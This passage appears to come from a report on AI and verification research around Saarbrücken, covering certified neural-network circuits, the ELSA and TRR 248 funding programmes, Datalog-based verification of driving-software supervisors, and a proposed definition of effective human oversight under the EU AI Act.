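A third of the network scores 94 per cent on photos where the whole network scores 7 per cent, probably because the score for the crocodile circuit counts only crocodile photos. A circuit that labelled every photo "crocodile" would score 100 per cent. The comparison with ordinary circuits is fairer, since both have this advantage, but it still does not measure how often a circuit would mistake something else for a crocodile.

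The pictures that activate each component are separate evidence that the method removes the right components. In the crocodile circuit, the method kept components that respond to teeth and removed one that responds to birds. In the circuit for digital watches, the vote removed components that respond mainly to hands and wrists, which often appear in photos of watches.

Anani and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. On three simple language tasks, the certified and ordinary circuits both had perfect accuracy, but the certified ones had 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections. The researchers expect the method to work on larger language models but have not tested this, so it is unclear how much it would help with the models used now.

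Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) worked on guarantees for circuits at the same time. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, they used software that verifies neural networks to show that a circuit stays faithful to the model when the input changes slightly. This is a different guarantee because it takes the circuit as given and varies the input. So far, it works only on small models.

### ELSA

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), an EU research network that Fritz coordinates from CISPA, partly funded the 2025 and 2026 papers. It started in September 2022 with 26 research institutions and companies, including ETH Zurich, the University of Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute. In *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center*, Theobald put the budget at about 7.5 million euros from the EU and 2.5 million from the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

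According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, ELSA set itself three "grand challenges": guarantees of robustness, private and robust learning across many data holders, and meaningful human oversight of decisions made with AI. The joint work on certification belongs to the first. The network also chose six fields for applying its research, including health, autonomous driving and cybersecurity.

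MPI-INF's part in ELSA is less clear, because the formal partner is the Max Planck Society and the partner lists do not name MPI-INF. Research.fi's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI* records 3,430,875 euros for CISPA and 231,250 euros for the Max Planck Society, and some or all of the Society's share may have gone to other institutes.

MPI-INF scientists do take part in practice, since Schiele co-wrote both ELSA-funded papers. Angelov (2026), in the April 2026 presentation *ELSA*, included the paper on pixel-level explanations among the network's example results. MPI-INF and CISPA are also connected through ELLIS, the European network of machine learning researchers on which ELSA builds. Saarland Informatics Campus's *Saarbrücken becomes part of the European network ELLIS for research on AI* lists Schiele and Christian Theobalt of MPI-INF, Fritz of CISPA, and two researchers from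 MPI-SWS.

ELSA was due to end in August 2025, but the European Commission extended it by a year. Engel (2025), in *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026*, counted more than 220 papers that acknowledged the network and twelve small companies that had each received 60,000 euros. Fifteen more institutions joined later, bringing the total to over 40.

The extension ran until 31 August 2026, so the funded project should now be over. In April its members were planning a final assembly and had several further applications under way, including one to the German research ministry. Fritz is also a principal investigator in ELLIOT, a European project to build open AI models that handle several kinds of data, and sits on the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act.

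## Joint research centres: TRR 248 on perspicuous computing and the trusted-AI centres

The papers by Schiele and Fritz come from two research groups. TRR 248, a research centre of Saarbrücken and Dresden, is a much larger joint programme. Its roughly 80 researchers study how to build computer systems that people can understand. MPI-INF helped start it in 2019 but left after four years. CISPA became a partner in 2023, and DFKI is among the partners for the period beginning in 2027.

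### Twelve years of DFG funding

Collaborative Research Centres are long-term university research programmes funded by the DFG. In the "Transregio" version, abbreviated TRR, two or three universities apply together and share the work. Each centre consists of many projects with their own leaders. The DFG decides on funding every four years, for up to twelve years in total.

Only universities and similar institutions that can award doctorates may apply for a DFG Collaborative Research Centre. Saarland University is therefore the applicant for TRR 248, with TU Dresden as co-applicant. The research institutes take part by leading projects. According to the DFG's *Collaborative Research Centres*, the DFG was spending 882 million euros on 263 such centres in 2025, an average of about 3.4 million each. TRR 248 gets about 3.3 million a year, close to that average.

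| Period | DFG funding | Speaker | Partners named besides the two universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 11 million euros | Holger Hermanns (Saarbrücken) | MPI-INF, MPI-SWS |
| 2023–2026 | about 13 million euros | Hermanns until the end of 2024, then Raimund Dachselt (Dresden) | MPI-SWS, CISPA, researchers in Vienna and Freiburg |
| 2027–2030 | about 13 million euros | Dachselt | DFKI, CISPA, MPI-SWS, researchers in Freiburg, Braunschweig and Vienna |

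About six million euros of the first grant went to Saarland. In the second period, Saarbrücken's share rose to eight million, according to the Center for Perspicuous Computing's own news service (CPEC, 2022). TU Dresden's *Für verständliche und kontrollierbare Softwaresysteme* (2026) announced the third and final grant on 26 November. It gives the sum as "around 13 million" euros, which is probably the roughly 12.5 million the universities had applied for, rounded up.

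### Explanations during operation and afterwards

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected the woman, but the on-board computer had classified the signal as false, and experts needed weeks to find this out. Saarland Informatics Campus' *New Collaborative Research Center* (2018) used the accident to explain why the centre was needed. In it, Hermanns, who leads the university's group for dependable systems and software, said that computer systems calculate and pass on results without a built-in way to explain their behaviour. He wanted them to be more like a navigation device that gives drivers directions and the reasons for them.

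CPEC calls a system "perspicuous" if it can give such an account of itself. The researchers distinguish explanations at run time, while the system is working, from those at inspection time, after a fault or when engineers want to improve the system. They also study how to design systems that can provide both. The two kinds have different requirements. If a self-driving car reaches the limits of its software and hands control back to the driver, the explanation must be short enough for the driver to act on it at once. Investigators of an accident like the one in Tempe have weeks and want details, but they depend on what the car recorded.

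The centre also distinguishes "explications" from explanations. An explication is a mathematical structure that analysis software produces, such as a chain of causes, and an explanation is a version of it that a person can follow. The centre therefore employs psychologists, lawyers and specialists in language and graphics alongside logicians. In one current project, Vera Demberg, Anna Maria Feit and Jörg Hoffmann study what information an automated system should give the people who oversee it, such as those in a control centre for drones. An early result was an app that lets drivers look into their car's software and see a diesel's exhaust values in real time.

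Hermanns's diagnosis still largely holds after eight years. Many AI systems give reasons for their answers when a user asks, but a plausible reason may not be the real one.

### MPI-INF's part in the centre

Christoph Weidenbach, who leads the Automation of Logic group, was the only investigator from MPI-INF when the centre started. MPI-SWS had three: Maria Christakis, Rupak Majumdar and Joël Ouaknine. The DFG renewed the centre in 2022. TU Dresden's *Grundlagenforschung für eine verständliche Cyber-Physische Welt* (2022) names MPI-INF as a partner for the first four years only, and MPI-SWS and CISPA as partners for the second period.

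The project lists mostly agree with this. CPEC lists Weidenbach under one project, on the supervision of technical systems, which ended with the first period. The DFG's *TRR 248* also lists him under a current project on description logics, which are formal languages for recording knowledge. However, the DFG's list probably keeps everyone who ever led a project, since it still includes Matthias Hein and Sarah Gaggl under current projects where CPEC does not. The DFG's list of participating institutions also omits MPI-INF. The institute has therefore very likely had no project in the centre since the end of 2022, and it is not among the partners for 2027–2030. It is still linked to the centre through Demberg, who takes part for the university but also heads a group at MPI-INF.

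The other changes of partner also have more to do with people than with institutional policy. CISPA's entry brought in no new investigator. Bernd Finkbeiner had been in the centre from the start under the university's name, and *Collaborative Research Center on Perspicuous Computing receives another double-digit million amount*, from Saarland Informatics Campus, lists him as representing CISPA. Vienna became a partner after Christakis moved there from MPI-SWS, and Freiburg after the psychologist Markus Langer moved there from Saarbrücken. CISPA remains a partner for the final period, despite its reorganisation after the security audit.

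### A supervisor for software updates

Weidenbach's project dealt with driving software in cars, which manufacturers update often although safety approval for each version takes a long time. In 2020, Weidenbach, Hermanns and others from Saarbrücken and Dresden had proposed running an approved version and an updated version side by side, with a small program, the supervisor, comparing them. If the two versions agree for long enough, the updated one can also count as safe.

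*A Datalog Hammer for Supervisor Verification Conditions Modulo Simple Linear Arithmetic* (Bromberger, Dragoste and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for checking the supervisor itself. Martin Bromberger and Weidenbach are at MPI-INF and the other four authors are in Dresden, so the paper ties MPI-INF more to Dresden than to its neighbours on the campus.

Their first test case is a lane change assistant. The two versions of the driving software use different sensors, such as video and laser. Each suggests actions, labels them safe or unsafe, and supplies evidence such as the distance and speed of nearby cars. The supervisor then applies these rules:

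- If a version labels an action unsafe, or its own evidence contradicts its claim that the action is safe, the supervisor rules the action out for that version.
- If the approved version labels an action unsafe, the supervisor also rules it out for the updated version.
- From what remains, the supervisor takes an action that the updated version suggests, or failing that, one from the approved version.
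- If nothing remains, it takes an emergency action.

One rule about evidence rejects the suggestion to slow down and move to the left if the car's reduced speed is numerically greater than the distance to the vehicle in front. The speed is presumably used as a rough estimate of stopping distance.

#### From numbers to a finite list of facts

Such rules are hard to check because speeds and distances can take infinitely many values. Bromberger and colleagues translate the rules into Datalog, a simple language of facts and if-then rules that comes from database research. They call the translation a "hammer". One of their examples has three rules about a number x and two properties, P and Q:

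- If x ≤ 1, then x has property P.
- If x > 1, then x does not have property P.
- If 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and x has P, then x also has Q.

Suppose we want to know whether every number from 0 to 1 has Q. The method works as follows:

1. Cut the number line wherever a rule mentions a number. This gives four intervals: below 0, from 0 to 1, above 1 and up to 2, and above 2. All the numbers in one interval give the same answer to every comparison in the rules.
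2. Pick a test point from each interval, such as −1, 0, 2 and 3.
3. Replace each comparison with a label, and list which test points have it. The label "at most 1", for instance, belongs to −1 and 0. No arithmetic is left after this step.
4. Let a Datalog program draw every possible conclusion. It finds that 0 has P and therefore Q. Since 0 stands for its whole interval, every number from 0 to 1 has Q.

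For the numbers from 0 to 2, the answer to the same question is no. The test point 2 does not have P, so no rule gives it Q, and the method has found a counterexample.

The researchers proved that the translated problem always has the same answer as the original, so checking four test points is enough to answer a question about infinitely many numbers. A statement about two variables can need two test points per interval, because two numbers in the same interval can have different properties.

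The method works only if the comparisons are simple, such as "x is less than 5". If rules could freely limit the difference between two unknown numbers, no program could answer every question about them. The lane rules contain a subtraction, but once the known facts are filled in, only simple comparisons remain.

#### Test cases and running times

The second test case is the control program of a supercharged General Motors engine. It sets the timing of ignition and fuel injection from the engine's speed and the pressure and temperature of the incoming air. One set of rules looks up a basic value in a table, such as the value for engine speeds between 880 and 1,100 revolutions a minute. A second set corrects the value if the air is too hot, typically above about 80°C, because fuel that burns too early can damage the engine. The researchers left out a further correction, which uses the engine's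 knock sensor.

They set 16 problems, eight for each case. Some were about whether a certain situation can occur, such as an ignition value outside the safe range, or a lane change that the updated version suggests and the approved version contradicts. Others were about every possible case, such as whether the engine program has a value for all sensor readings. Half of the 16 statements were true and half were false. Each tool had 40 minutes per problem:

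| Tool | Problems it could express | Problems solved | Slowest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog hammer (SPASS-SPL with Rulewerk) | 16 | 16 | 22.6 seconds |
| Vampire, on the translated problems | 16 | 14 | 526.5 seconds |
| Z3 | 16 | 7 | 209.7 seconds |
| CVC4 | 16 | 7 | 0.4 seconds |
| Spacer | 6 | 6 | 0.1 seconds |

The hammer took 0.2 seconds on each lane problem, which had 15 to 32 test points, and 1 to 22.6 seconds on the engine problems, which had 310 to 1,609.

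The general-purpose solver CVC4 proved one true statement about the engine in 0.1 seconds, while the hammer needed 12.4 seconds. But CVC4 and Z3, another general-purpose solver, failed on all eight false statements. Engineers also need to know which statements are false, since a false statement can mean that the engine program has no value for some sensor reading. Problems from other researchers would make the comparison more convincing, but Bromberger and colleagues looked for suitable ones and found none.

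According to CPEC, Weidenbach's project aims for supervision in a loop that runs several times a second. At 0.2 seconds each, checks on the lane problems would be just about fast enough, although the researchers measured this on a server and not on a car's computer. In *A Sorted Datalog Hammer for Supervisor Verification Conditions Modulo Simple Linear Arithmetic* (2022), Bromberger, Dragoste and colleagues made the method faster by leaving out test points that a rule doesn't need. The new version also accepts whole numbers and more kinds of comparison.

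A proof about the supervisor covers its rules but not the evidence it receives. If both versions of the driving software overlook a pedestrian, the supervisor will follow its rules correctly and still wrongly conclude that the road is clear. Two sets of sensors make this less likely. Under the printed rules, a warning from the approved version blocks the updated one, but no rule lets the updated version block the approved one. This makes sense while the updated version is on trial, but it means the supervisor could ignore a correct warning from the newer software.

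### What effective human oversight requires

The centre's second period gave more weight to people and the law. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems but does not define when oversight is effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition. Its seven authors, none of them from MPI-INF, are computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and a psychologist from Saarland University, DFKI, Dresden and Freiburg. Three of them lead projects in TRR 248.

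They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions. Suppose that a university uses an AI tool to assess applications and recommend whom to admit, and that a member of staff oversees the tool:

- Causal power: the person must be able to change the outcome. Here it may be enough to overrule a recommendation and report the problem to the tool's provider. If the admissions committee ignores such objections by default, the power is only apparent.
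- Epistemic access: the person must know enough to notice a risk and to know what to do about it. This includes some understanding of the tool, and enough social knowledge to recognise an unfair ranking.
- Self-control: the person must be able to make a decision and carry it out. Someone who has hardly slept may not be, and some oversight jobs are so dull that nobody could keep their mind on them.
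- Fitting intentions: the person must want to reduce the risk. A racist could have all the necessary power, knowledge and self-control, and use them to mark down people of colour whom the tool had ranked highly.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. On this view, effective oversight consists of moral responsibility and fitting intentions. A university therefore can't fairly blame a staff member for an unjust rejection they could not have noticed or prevented. This partly answers critics who fear that companies will use human oversight to make flawed systems look acceptable.

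Sterz and colleagues also examine 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, including training, tiredness and time pressure. Perspicuity, the centre's main subject, makes a system easier to understand, but this improves only epistemic access, one of the four conditions. Even a perfectly clear admissions tool would still need an attentive person with the authority to overrule it.

Some of the other factors suggest simple improvements. Staff could judge an application before they see the tool's recommendation, so that it does not influence them. Accountability may make people more careful because they have to justify their decisions, but if they must write a report every time they overrule the tool, they may stop overruling it.

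Ben Green, a critic whom Sterz and colleagues discuss at length, cites evidence that people are often bad at overseeing automated systems and tend to trust them too much. The four conditions help to explain such failures, but Sterz and colleagues did not test whether meeting them leads to better decisions. They also do not say how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", arguing that a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. That is reasonable for a definition, but a regulator who has to approve a particular system still needs a threshold.

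*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) developed the idea further, using workshops and research on designing good jobs. It advises designers of the screens that people use for oversight. These designers may make good intentions more likely by making the work more satisfying, although they cannot keep out people with bad intentions.

### CERTAIN and the other joint centres

Kevin Baum of DFKI, one of the paper's authors, is also a contact for a project at CERTAIN, DFKI's centre for trusted AI. According to CERTAIN's *Perspicuity and Societal Risk*, the project brings law and ethics into research on human oversight of systems while they run and when people inspect them later. It is meant to produce guidelines for TRR 248's research and for future policy. The partners are Saarland University and TU Dresden, so MPI-INF is not involved.

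TRR 248 has a project with the same title under Hermanns and the Dresden lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg. The two are almost certainly one project listed by both centres, so it counts only once as evidence of cooperation. DFKI had another link to TRR 248 from the beginning through Antonio Krüger, who has posts at both the university and DFKI and works on how a machine can safely hand control to a person. The final funding period therefore made an existing tie formal.

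MPI-INF has a clearer place in the Saarbrücken unit of the ELLIS network, through Schiele and Theobalt. The campus also has a DFG research training group for doctoral students on "neuroexplicit" models, which combine neural networks with explicit, human-readable models, so its subject is close to that of TRR 248.

Google funds VIA, its visual computing centre with MPI-INF, so the institute did not need a university to apply on its behalf.
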